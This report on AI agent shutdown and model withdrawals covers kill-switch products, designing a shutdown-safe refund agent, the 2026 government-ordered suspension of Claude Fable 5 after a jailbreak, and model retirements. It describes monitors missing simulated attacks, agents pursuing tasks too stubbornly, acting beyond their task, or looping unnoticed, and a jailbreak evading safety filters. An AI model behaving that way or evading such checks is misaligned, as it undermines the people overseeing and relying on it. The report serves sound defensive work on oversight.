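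The NCSC advises organisations to deny network access by default and permit only the connections the task needs. It describes four levels of restriction, from open access to no outside network at all, with the model running on the organisation's own machines. It also recommends logs that nobody can alter, covering both the agent's transcripts and its network traffic. Organisations may want to run new agents only during office hours at first, then allow nights and weekends once the controls have been shown to work.

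The NCSC also asks organisations to make an agent's traffic easy for outsiders to trace, because the people who need to stop an agent may not be its owners. Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI traced them to its own tests four days later, according to Perez. An outsider that doesn't know who runs the agents can only block them from its own systems. If the traffic includes a name and a contact address, the outsider can also contact someone who can shut the agents down.

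This advice is sensible but not binding, and the NCSC expects effective practice to change. Following it takes fairly little work for a company with only one agent, but a company with several hundred would first have to find them all.

### Kill switches for sale

Security companies have begun to sell tools for stopping agents. In the best-known launch, the American company CrowdStrike added an "AI Kill Switch" to Falcon Guardian, its software for monitoring agents, on 3 November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an 'off switch' for misbehaving AI agents*. CrowdStrike says that when an authorised administrator triggers the switch, the software terminates the agent, prevents it from starting again, cuts its access to the corporate network and records every action.

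These are the vendor's claims, and its announcement is a little confusing about where the switch works. CrowdStrike writes that the stop "starts on the endpoint", meaning the laptop or server where the agent runs, but a few lines later writes that it works first at the gateway, a checkpoint for AI traffic, and "soon" on the endpoint. In a second announcement, CrowdStrike (2026) argues that tools which only watch the network can't stop an agent's action, because the action happens on the endpoint, and can't detect anything when the agent uses a model on the same machine. By that reasoning, a stop at the gateway would seem to have some of the same weaknesses until the endpoint version arrives.

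In the kettle refund example, this would be roughly a category 0 stop. It might be what the shop needs if an attacker had taken over the agent, but someone would still have to deal with the 12.

CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, exaggerated when he said that companies "never had the off button, and now they do". Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) had already described an "Agent Kill Switch" from Salesforce's MuleSoft in September, which targets the resources that agents need to run. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists several more. JetStream Security's version disables one agent without disturbing the others, and Trust3 AI's can trigger automatically when an agent's security score drops below a set level.

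A better objection is that a stop button only helps if someone notices that an agent needs stopping. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, told Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that the hard part is "knowing which one to stop, in time, and proving afterward what it did". Mitiga has its own products to sell, but the evidence supports Parnes. Anthropic tested the monitoring described in its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, against 40 simulated attacks designed to be difficult, with ten monitoring trials. Axios reports that the monitor missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time. It caught the other 12 in some trials and missed them in others. Because the attacks were difficult and Anthropic has since changed its models, these results don't show how often a shop would miss a faulty refund agent.

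Ordinary faults can also go unnoticed. Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, retells a story from a developers' website about a system of four research agents. Two of them passed messages back and forth thousands of times a day for eleven days while every health check passed. Somebody noticed only when the bill reached $47,000. The story is second-hand but plausible, because each message looked like normal work.

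Check Point, a security company that sells protection for agents, argues that stopping an agent should be the last resort. The Finnish technology outlet ETN reports that the company distinguishes agents that an attacker has hijacked from agents that pursue their task too stubbornly. It wants hijacked agents stopped immediately and automatically, because people can't react fast enough. It says stubborn agents are much more common, and that stopping one also ends its useful work, such as migrating software or handling a customer's request. If this happens too often, staff will look for ways around the security system.

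Check Point prefers to redirect these agents. Its software compares each planned action with the original task, allows safe actions, blocks dangerous ones and offers a safe alternative where it can. In the company's own research tests, offering an alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished their tasks nearly as often as they did with no protection. The company didn't test a commercial product. Its case for redirecting is also about stubborn agents, but the result it reports is about attacks.

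Redirecting would probably have suited the agent that posted its contest entry to GitHub, because the right alternative, posting it to Slack, was obvious. It is less suitable when nobody knows what is wrong, because the software needs a correct description of the task to suggest a safe step. If the shop gave the agent the wrong list of customers, every refund would still match the assigned task.

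TechInformed's *AI kill switch misses the point* goes further and argues that a company relying on a kill switch has already made a basic mistake, because a properly governed agent never receives a task outside policy. This argument has a lot of merit, since a payment limit that works is better than a fast response to an overpayment. But the refund agent needs permission to pay refunds, and it can do plenty of harm within that permission. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said more modestly in August that relying on detection after an incident "will not be enough".

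### Designing a production agent for shutdown

The shop might not need an agent to pay the refunds. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that five countries' cyber agencies published in May 2026, advises organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive tasks. The four hundred refunds are identical, so a short conventional program could pay them and keep an exact count. The agent could still read the complaints and decide who is owed what, which needs judgement.

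If the agent does make the payments, the shop should keep a record outside the agent of every step, written once before the step and once after it. Without these records, nobody could draw up the table of 12 refunds. The shop can also limit how many refunds are in progress at once. An agent that handles two at a time never leaves more than two in doubt, though the whole job may take six times as long. Irreversible steps should come last, so the shop should email the customer only after the payment company has confirmed the refund.

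The instruction to stop has to be stored where the agent can read it but not change it. In Hemingway's first experiment, the agent checks an external flag before each action and stops after 50 steps regardless. The demonstration stores the flag in an environment variable, which a program normally receives only when it starts, so changing it from outside wouldn't stop an agent that was already running. Hemingway recommends a separate database or flag service for real use, which fixes this. The sample code also lets the agent continue when the flag is missing, although the post advises stopping. That advice is right for a payment agent, which should stop if it can't find out whether it may continue. The shop then has to accept that a failure of the flag service will halt its refunds. Since the agent checks the flag only between actions, an action already under way will still finish.

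A spending limit works even when nobody has noticed a problem. If the payment company refused to pay more than $32,000 for this job, a careless restart of all 400 refunds would hit the limit. At least $20,240 has already gone out, so at most 147 more payments could go through, and the shop would lose no more than $11,760 instead of $20,560. But if the restart begins at the top of the list, all of that money goes to people who already have their refund, and the 138 customers at the bottom get nothing.

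A register should record every agent, timer and queue that the main agent starts, at the moment it starts, along with the keys it holds. The helper agents' keys should expire when the main agent's do. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular, a security company, says in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* that he favours separate identities and credentials with time limits, so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity".

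A company should decide who can stop an agent before the agent starts work, as the NCSC and its partner agencies advised in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Who may do so by law is a separate matter. IT Brew raises the case of an agent inside bought software, where the vendor and the customer's head of IT may each think the decision is theirs. Harshil Parikh of Checkmarx, a security vendor, said in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* that somebody must be able to stop an agent "immediately, without a meeting".

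People who are allowed to stop a system may still not do it. Perez describes a man who was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the marked button beside them, which anyone was allowed to use. He died ten days later. With agents, people often lack the means to stop them as well. Perez had two language models sort reports of AI harm under rules fixed in advance, and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept. That share may be too high, because incidents that are stopped early are less likely to be reported. Where a stop had been possible but didn't happen, the technical capacity for it was mostly what was missing for agentic systems, while the obstacles for informational and economic harms were mostly legal or institutional.

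The shop can test whether it has that capacity by running the refund job on a test copy with fake money and cutting the agent off at random moments, sometimes between two steps and sometimes in the middle of one. Each time, staff restart the job, let it finish and add up what the test payment company has paid out. If the total ever differs from $32,000, the agent isn't ready for real customers.

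## What happens when a provider suddenly withdraws a model that many customers share?

The online shop can practise stopping its own agent, but it can't choose when the provider withdraws the model the agent runs on. If the provider does so without warning, the shop, its rivals and the software companies it buys from may all lose the same model within an hour or two. This happened to everyone who used Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026.

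### From release to removal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went to the general public with filters that block dangerous requests about hacking. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing software flaws before attackers can use them. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that customers could use Fable 5 the same day through Anthropic's API, Amazon's cloud service AWS, Microsoft Foundry and other channels.

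Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and sells its models. That week, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a different account from Politico, in which the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

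Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. The models were still running when the 90 minutes ended. Anthropic says the written directive arrived at 5:21 pm. Herrera and Nolan, citing a copy that Bloomberg obtained, report that Anthropic now needed government approval to offer either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, and that it risked criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

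Some reports, including one by NDTV, count the 90 minutes from the directive, but Axios counts them from the earlier phone call. The removal itself took longer. Anthropic posted its suspension notice at 8:50 pm, about three and a half hours after receiving the directive, according to the copy in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). AWS followed, apparently at 9:26 pm. AWS explained in its notice, reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 pm. APIYI, which resells access to models, announced its own pause at 10:25 pm Eastern time in *claude-fable-5 supply paused* (2026).

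The directive covered only foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. The law firm Steptoe explains that giving such a person access to controlled technology counts as an export to their home country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too. Fable 5 stayed off until 1 July.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

David Sacks, a White House adviser, publicly gave the government's version of events, which Nolan reports. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had found the jailbreak, and that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the administration then reluctantly imposed the controls. Officials also told Politico that the controls were a last resort.

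The government was concerned about how capable the underlying model was. Herrera and Nolan describe Mythos as able to find unknown flaws in software and combine them into complete attacks without help, and Bessent worried about attacks on the financial system. An official told Axios that no other model on the market posed the same threat because none had reached that level. If so, a jailbreak of Fable 5 is more worrying than a jailbreak of a weaker model, because Fable's filters block more dangerous capabilities. Steptoe notes that Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator, also said he agreed with the administration.

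Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the procedure. It described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read particular code and fix any flaws. The flaws in the demonstration were few, minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that no provider can currently prevent every jailbreak, so withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases. It also said that it had received only verbal evidence and that the letter gave no specifics. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained.

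The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic later tested eight models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write the same code that Fable 5 had written for Amazon to demonstrate how a flaw could be exploited. This is good evidence that the known results of the jailbreak were harmless, although Anthropic ran the tests itself and had not mentioned the exploit code in its statement of 12 June. The tests are weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could have obtained from Fable 5 by using the same method on a different target. Government officials worried about that possibility but gave no technical evidence for it in their public statements.

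The government may have had other reasons. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. According to Nolan, the basis for that suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company. Neither the evidence for the suspicion nor Amazon's report appears to be public.

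### What customers saw

According to a developer's account, *Claude Fable 5 went offline in 72 hours*, software that called the models directly got an error on every API call that evening, with no grace period for migrating.

The error message could also be misleading. APIYI published the one its customers received through Bedrock, AWS's service for running models. It had status code 500, which indicates a fault inside the server, and included advice to try again, although the software had already tried three times. Nobody could tell from this message that a government had ordered the model shut off, and an engineer might have spent Friday night looking for a fault in working code. IsDown's copies of the Anthropic and AWS notices are both labelled "minor", so a company whose monitoring alerts people only to major incidents might not have been alerted.

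When GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from Copilot, its coding assistant, it told users that Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 still worked. Some customers may have moved to another model automatically. *Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2*, a Japanese post on whether Opus 4.8 had become worse after the suspension, summarises documentation saying that Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, can switch to a fallback model when the first choice is unavailable. The post adds that people who believe they are using one model may have been using a chain of models. Complaints about quality after a withdrawal are therefore hard to judge, because users may not know which model gave the bad answer.

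The withdrawal probably disrupted agents most. Anthropic sold Fable 5 largely for long jobs in which the model plans in stages, hands parts of the work to other agents and checks the results. Such an agent would have failed at its next call to the model, leaving its files half changed and its keys still valid, as in the kettle recall. Anthropic, AWS and GitHub did not mention running agents in their notices, and it is unclear how many stopped partway.

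Another model can't always take over a long task partway through. Fable 5 accepts up to a million tokens (pieces of words) at once, and the record of a long task may be too big for another model. InfoQ also notes that the API behaves differently for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. For example, extended reasoning is always on, so a request written for Fable 5 may need changes before another model can handle it properly.

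It is less clear whether subscribers can get refunds. Tech Jacks Solutions advised them to ask Anthropic whether they were eligible. A refund of a monthly fee wouldn't compensate a team for the hours it spent moving its software to another model.

The suspension also interrupted defensive security work. By late May, Glasswing partners had reported more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software within a month. A separate scan of over 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos had produced 23,019 findings, of which Anthropic rated 6,202 as high or critical. These figures predate Mythos 5, so they show the scale of the work but not how much of it the suspension stopped. Partners who still had the earlier model, Mythos Preview, could presumably keep using it, because the directive didn't cover it. People could also still repair flaws the models had already found. Nevertheless, a group of security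 experts led by Alex Stamos complained in an open letter, quoted by Steptoe, that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders".

### How much damage it did

NDTV wrote that thousands of businesses and "countless" workflows had come to a halt. Ashish Tandon of the Indian security company Indusface told NDTV that Indian firms had suffered "an operational shock". The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 before it went offline. These accounts may be true, but they include no names of affected organisations and no figures for the losses.

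In *Total Recall*, the research company Forrester took nearly the opposite view, that substantial harm to businesses was unlikely because most had not yet built the model into anything important. This is also an estimate, but the reasons for it are good. Fable 5 had been out for three days, cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, and required customers to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. Microsoft had already removed it from a menu for its own staff because of that requirement. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", but that must be closer to the number who could have used it than to the number who depended on it by Friday.

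Anthropic's other models also stayed available. A team that had moved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 on Tuesday could go back on Friday, probably with its old prompts (the written instructions its software sends to the model) still in place. Having those models to return to probably protected more customers than Fable's short time in service did. If the directive had covered every Claude model, it would have affected software that companies had spent a year or two building around them, and Fable being new would not have helped those customers.

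The opposite case is also worrying. If the government had suspended Fable 5 after a year and left Opus 4.8 running, many customers would already have deleted their old prompts and given Fable 5 jobs that Opus 4.8 couldn't do well.

Researchers can use outages to estimate how much less people produce when they lose a model. An ordinary hour is a poor comparison, because overload causes some outages and tends to happen when many people are busy. A better design compares two groups during the same outage, such as programmers who rely on the failed model and similar programmers who use a different one.

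Researchers would also have to follow both groups for some days afterwards. Someone who loses an assistant for an hour may do the work later that day, and a study that looked only at that hour would count the delayed work as lost. Researchers also can't estimate the effect of an 18-day suspension by multiplying the effect of a one-hour outage by the number of hours, because people can't put everything off for 18 days but do have time to find another tool.

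### Why everyone loses the model at once

Suppose 100 companies each run their own system, and each system is down one day in every hundred. On an average day, about one company's system is down, and its customers can go to the other 99. Now suppose all 100 companies use the same hosted model, which is also down one day in a hundred. Each company has as much downtime as before, but all the outages fall on the same day, so no company can serve another's customers.

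Shared dependence can also be hard to see. A company may rely on Claude without having a contract with Anthropic, because its help desk software uses the model. On 30 July, after Fable 5 had returned, a fault at an outside model provider disrupted the model in Copilot, according to GitHub's *Copilot model Claude Fable 5 experiencing elevated errors* (2026). GitHub could tell its customers what was happening but had to wait for that provider to help fix it. Forrester advises companies to ask their software suppliers which models are in each product and whether the suppliers have tested a replacement.

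When a provider withdraws a popular model, its customers all try to move at once. Suppose one provider handles 600,000 requests a minute and a second handles 400,000, with room for 20% more. If the first provider stops, the second can take only 80,000 of its 600,000 requests, or about 13%. The second provider might add machines within days, but until then it has to turn away most of the new customers or slow down service for everyone. Customers who had reserved capacity with it in advance would get through, but those who had only opened an account might not.

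### When the substitute fails too

Opus 4.8 was the obvious substitute for Fable 5's customers, but it produced errors several times during the suspension. The first errors began about 73 minutes after Anthropic's notice and lasted 12 minutes, according to a list compiled by IsDown (2026). On 16 June, about 10% of requests to all Sonnet and Opus models failed for 37 minutes, and Opus 4.8 kept producing errors for another 80 minutes (Pingoru, 2026). The next day, paying customers saw "Overloaded" errors from Opus 4.8 for about 1.7 hours, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). It isn't clear that displaced Fable 5 users caused any of these errors, and Opus 4.8 had also produced errors earlier that week, before the suspension.

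A 10% error rate is tolerable for someone chatting with a model, but an agent may need 50 successful calls in a row. If each call fails independently 10% of the time, the agent has a 0.5% chance of completing all 50 without an error. Allowing one retry per call raises the chance of completing them all to about 61%, and allowing two raises it to 95%. Retrying is therefore the right response to a brief fault, but it is useless after a withdrawal, so an error message that advises customers to try again does harm in that case.

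Models from the same provider can also fail together. On 3 September, one fault affected Fable 5 and 5.1, Mythos 5 and 5.1, and three versions of Opus, including 4.8, according to Pulsetic's *Incident #6939*. A customer whose backup for Fable 5 was Opus 4.8 would have switched from one failing model to another.

How well a substitute works depends on what has gone wrong. For a customer who normally uses Fable 5 through AWS, the choices look like this:

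| Substitute | Provider withdraws Fable 5 only | Provider withdraws all its models | AWS fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 through Google Cloud | No help | No help | Works |
| Opus 4.8 through AWS | Works | No help | No help |
| Another provider's model through AWS | Works | Works if there is capacity | No help |
| Another provider's model on machines outside AWS | Works | Works if there is capacity | Works if there is capacity |
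| A published model on the customer's own computers | Works | Works | Works |
| Trained staff | Slow | Slow | Slow |

The first row is the easiest to get wrong, because a customer may have contracts with three cloud companies that all offer the same model, and one withdrawal then cuts off all three. The fifth row looks best but is expensive, because the customer has to buy or rent enough computers for its busiest day and leave them mostly idle. The model may also be weaker, which hardly matters for routine jobs such as sorting emails but may rule the option out for hard programming work.

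Forrester warns against simply moving to a European or Chinese provider, since those models are also subject to their own governments and export rules. It still recommends foreign providers as a backup. This is reasonable, because a customer is less likely to have both models withdrawn by their governments in the same week than to lose one.

### Preparing for the next withdrawal

Providers could easily fix the error message. After a withdrawal, the API should return an error that software can recognise, with the name of the withdrawn model, an instruction not to retry, and a list of models that still work. Anthropic already does something similar when Fable 5's filters block a request. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the API then gives refusal as the reason for stopping and identifies the filter responsible. But it marks the response as successful,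 so software that looks only for error codes may treat a refusal as finished work. To avoid this, the response to a withdrawal needs to be clearly marked as an error.

Some providers may be tempted to send the request to another model without saying so, since most customers would not notice. But users react badly to hidden changes, as Anthropic learned in the week of the launch. It had planned to make Fable 5 less useful for people developing rival advanced models without telling them when it did so (Willison, 2026). After an outcry, it apologised and promised to make the limits visible.

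Hidden substitution is also dangerous when a customer has tested a model for a particular job. Suppose a hospital uses a shared model to translate discharge instructions, which tell patients what medicines to take at home, and its staff have checked the translations in six languages. If the provider silently switches to a model that is weaker in Vietnamese, nobody will know to recheck the Vietnamese translations. It is better to let each customer choose beforehand whether to receive an error or a substitute, and to label every answer with the model that produced it. The hospital would choose the error, but a shop that uses the model to suggest gifts would accept a substitute.

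Providers should also keep a list of safety-critical users' phone numbers and call those users first. Nearly eight hours passed between the government's 1 pm call and Anthropic's public notice. Anthropic was contesting the demand for part of that time and may have hoped to avoid a withdrawal. A mistaken warning would also have made customers rush to other models unnecessarily. Even so, a hospital could have used those hours to bring in interpreters. Forrester points out that the law may sometimes forbid a provider from giving notice, so customers can't count on a warning.

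If an order allows it, the provider can refuse new tasks and give agents a limited time, perhaps half an hour, to finish the ones in progress. The June directive took effect immediately, so it did not allow this, at least for foreign users.

Customers first need a list of every place where they use a model, including in products they have bought. Developers often write a model's name directly into dozens of programs, and someone then has to find and change each one during the outage. If all the programs read the name from one settings file, a single edit is enough. The software should also include a circuit breaker, which is code that stops calling a service after a set number of failures. The software can then switch to a substitute or alert staff to take over.

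The substitute needs its own prompts, because wording that works well with one model may work badly with another. The hospital could keep 200 old discharge notes with translations that its interpreters have approved. Whenever it changed a prompt or a provider updated a model, it would run all 200 through both the main model and the substitute, and an interpreter would read the differences. The kind of mistake matters as well as the total score. If the substitute gets 194 notes right but all six mistakes are in doses of blood thinner, the hospital shouldn't use it for notes that mention blood thinners.

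The hospital should also send a small share of real work, perhaps 2%, through the substitute every week and have an interpreter check the results. This reveals an expired key or a cancelled account before an emergency does. It doesn't show whether the second supplier has room for the other 98%, so the hospital has to agree on that capacity in a contract. The hospital should also find out whether both suppliers rent their machines from the same cloud company.

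When both models fail, people have to do the work, and somebody should calculate in advance how much they can manage. If the hospital discharges 60 patients a day who need a translation, and an interpreter spends ten minutes on each, the work takes ten hours, and one interpreter on a six-hour shift can help only 36 patients. The hospital has to decide beforehand which 36 come first, probably those with new medicines, and what the other 24 will get. It might print standard sheets in each language for the most common operations and ask a nurse to call the 24 the next day with an interpreter on the line.

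## How does a planned retirement differ from a sudden withdrawal?

After either a planned retirement or a sudden withdrawal, requests from software that calls the model usually fail. Before a retirement, though, customers normally know the date and can test the old model and its successor on the same work while both are running. Customers who lost Fable 5 in a single evening had no such warning, but they got it back after 18 days. A retired model usually stays retired, so waiting can be a reasonable response to a suspension but not to a retirement.

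### How much notice customers get

The providers' published terms cover access through the API. The table compares the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (*Gemini deprecations*) and AWS (*Model lifecycle*). The AWS terms apply to models that joined Amazon Bedrock on or after 7 September 2026.

| Company | Minimum notice | Before the end date | After the end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months; three for specialised and image models; as little as two weeks for previews (early versions) | The model keeps working | Requests fail, unless the customer has arranged dedicated capacity |
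| Anthropic | 60 days | The model keeps working, and Anthropic emails active customers | Requests fail with a "not found" error |
| Google (Gemini API) | "Advance notice" of no stated length | The model keeps working | Requests fail, or Google sends them to a newer model |
| AWS (Bedrock) | Six months for most models, 45 days for others | New customers can't start; idle customers may lose access after 15 days | Requests fail, unless the customer has a private arrangement with the provider |

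Under the AWS rule about idle customers, a hospital that keeps an older model purely as a backup might discover in an emergency that it lost access weeks earlier because it never used the model. Testing the backup weekly with real work also prevents this.

Companies sometimes give less notice than their policies suggest. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that GPT-4o would leave the API on 14 January, three months later, although its policy promises six months for generally available models. Its schedule gives no reason. A reply in *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*, a thread on Google's developer forum, promises at least two weeks for previews, but Google announced the end of Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 26 February and shut it down 11 days later, on 9 March. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, which covers older models on Bedrock, promises at least six months but gives customers in Mumbai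 and Singapore 34 days for Claude 3 Haiku.

Customers can also pay more during a notice period. For many older models, AWS lets the provider raise the price after the first three months. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer* gives the higher price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens.

None of these periods protects a customer from a sudden withdrawal. OpenAI makes an explicit exception for safety and compliance. Anthropic now says it won't retire Fable 5 before 9 June 2027, but a government could still order the company to suspend the model before then.

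### The retirements of November and December 2026

Anthropic told developers on 30 September that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later. By 3 December, it listed the model as retired. Users of Anthropic's own app had lost the model much earlier. Hong reports in *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them* that it was due to leave the claude.ai model menu on 15 May. AWS plans to keep it on Bedrock until 8 April 2027, so the model has three end dates spread over almost eleven months.

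As of 18 November, OpenAI's schedule listed three image models for shutdown on 1 December, and GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December. OpenAI gave developers six months' notice for GPT-5 and o3. These were planned dates, so the schedule doesn't show whether the models stopped on those days.

On 8 October, Google declared Gemini 3.7 Flash deprecated, eight weeks after releasing it, and began automatically sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash now go to 3.6 Flash. This avoids an outage, but a developer who missed the announcement may now be using a model that nobody at their own company has tested. Five weeks later, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash as supported on Google's service for businesses.

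Google's two services can also differ on a model's retirement date. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer found a date of 20 October 2026 on one service and no date on the other. Sometimes a retirement seems to happen by accident. Users in *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date* reported "not found" errors from a model that was supposed to be available, but it worked again shortly afterwards. One user suspected that Google had disabled the wrong model.

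After a planned retirement, the error message is usually clear. Slides by quiver (2025) show Bedrock's response to a request for an old Claude model: "This model version has reached the end of its life." An engineer who reads that knows not to retry the request, unlike the engineers who received a general server error when Fable 5 was suddenly withdrawn.

### Why migration takes work

Changing the model's name in a settings file takes a minute. Most of the work is finding out what else has changed.

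The old model might have needed a firm instruction to keep letters short, and the new one might follow it so strictly that it leaves out the appeal deadline. The new model may also not support a setting the developer used. For example, many developers set temperature, which controls how much a model varies its wording, to zero to get consistent answers. Anthropic's newer models reject that setting with an error, so a developer moving from Sonnet 4.5 to its recommended successor, Sonnet 5.5, has to remove it and ask for consistency in the prompt.

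Programs that read the model's output can also break. In September, Google replaced its Antigravity agent with a version whose tools have different names. For example, the command for creating files changed from "write_file" to "write_to_file". A company's safety check that looked for the old name would report no problems while the new agent wrote files. Google shut down the old version 18 days after releasing the new one.

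A law or a promise to customers may prevent a developer from switching to the successor model. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, the developer of a family wellness app explained that the app's data had to stay in Canada. The recommended replacements seemed to run only in the United States, the European Union or an unspecified location worldwide. Google Cloud made Gemini 3.8 Flash available in Canada on 9 November, but the developer had expected the old model's status to change in October.

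A model's name can also mislead customers about what is being withdrawn. In *Clarification needed*, an OpenAI customer asked whether "gpt-5-mini" would remain available if only the version with a date in its name was ending. OpenAI's schedule now lists both as ending on the same day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model* reported that developers had about three months to move before February 2026, but two dated versions of GPT-4o stayed in the API for almost another year.

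Fine-tuned models are the hardest case because fine-tuning adjusts the weights of one particular model, and those adjustments don't work in a successor with different weights. The customer can keep only the training examples and use them to tune a new model. Existing OpenAI customers can create new fine-tuning jobs only until 6 January 2027, eight days before GPT-4o and its tuned versions stop. After that, a customer may have to take its examples to another company, such as Google Cloud, which opened fine-tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash in November.

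People who buy a product built on a model depend on the seller to warn them before the model is retired. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* told users of the automation service that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date unless they chose a replacement.

### A migration with tests that can fail

Suppose the insurer uses Sonnet 4.5 to read claims and write down the amount to pay, which another program then sends to the bank. With 60 days' notice, it could proceed like this:

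1. Find every use of the old model. Anthropic offers a usage file that shows which keys have called which models. The insurer also asks its software suppliers.
2. Save the old model's answers to 300 past claims whose correct amounts people have checked. Nobody can produce these answers after the end date.
3. Run the same 300 claims through the successor and on to a test copy of the payment program. Compare the amounts that the program would pay.
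4. Run both models on live claims for two weeks, paying from the old one's answers, and have people examine every disagreement.
5. Switch a small share of claims to the successor, then the rest, with at least two weeks left in which to go back.
6. Block the old model's name on the insurer's own network for an hour on a working morning, and see what breaks.

OpenAI also advises comparing the two models, and adds speed and cost to the comparison. Google Cloud gives customers who are already getting errors a shorter list of steps: switch the model, test the most important features, and release the update.

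The third step checks payments because the text can look fine even when the payment is wrong. If the old model wrote "1250" and the new one writes "1,250", a person would mark both correct, but a badly written payment program might stop reading at the comma and send the customer $1.

A successor can also score better overall and still make new mistakes. Say the old model got 291 of the 300 claims right and the successor gets 294. The successor may have corrected eight old mistakes and made five new ones. The insurer's staff know where the old model tends to go wrong and check for it, but they don't yet know to check for the five new mistakes. The insurer should therefore decide beforehand to stop the migration if the successor makes a wrong payment on any claim the old model handled correctly, and to resume only when somebody has explained the mistake.

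Even if the successor makes no mistakes on 300 typical claims, its true error rate could still be about 1%, which is 200 mistakes a month for an insurer that handles 20,000 claims. The fourth step uses live work for this reason. The sixth step finds programs missing from the list, though an hour-long block won't catch one that runs only at the end of the month.

### GPT-4o: two removals from ChatGPT

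People who talk to a model in an app can't run 300 test cases on its successor, and many wouldn't accept the successor even if it passed. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users at the same time. Thousands protested within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying users.

The second removal lasted. OpenAI announced it on 29 January 2026, according to AI CERTs, and took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February. By OpenAI's count, only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day. That could still be many people, since 0.1% of every 100 million users is 100,000. If OpenAI counted people on free accounts, who could no longer choose GPT-4o, the figure also understates the model's popularity among those who could.

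*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) is the most detailed study of the first protest. It covers 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and sorted it by theme. About 13% of posts described practical dependence, such as a business built around the model's behavior, and about 27% described an emotional bond. Some posts described both.

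The practical complaints resemble those of any customer facing a migration. One person who had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business called losing it without notice "a huge blow". Others found GPT-5 less creative. Migration guides don't cover the emotional complaints. Users had given the model names, relied on it for comfort, and wrote about its removal as a death. One said that a companion called Rui wouldn't be Rui on another model. This attachment to a particular model may explain why few posts discussed moving to a competitor.

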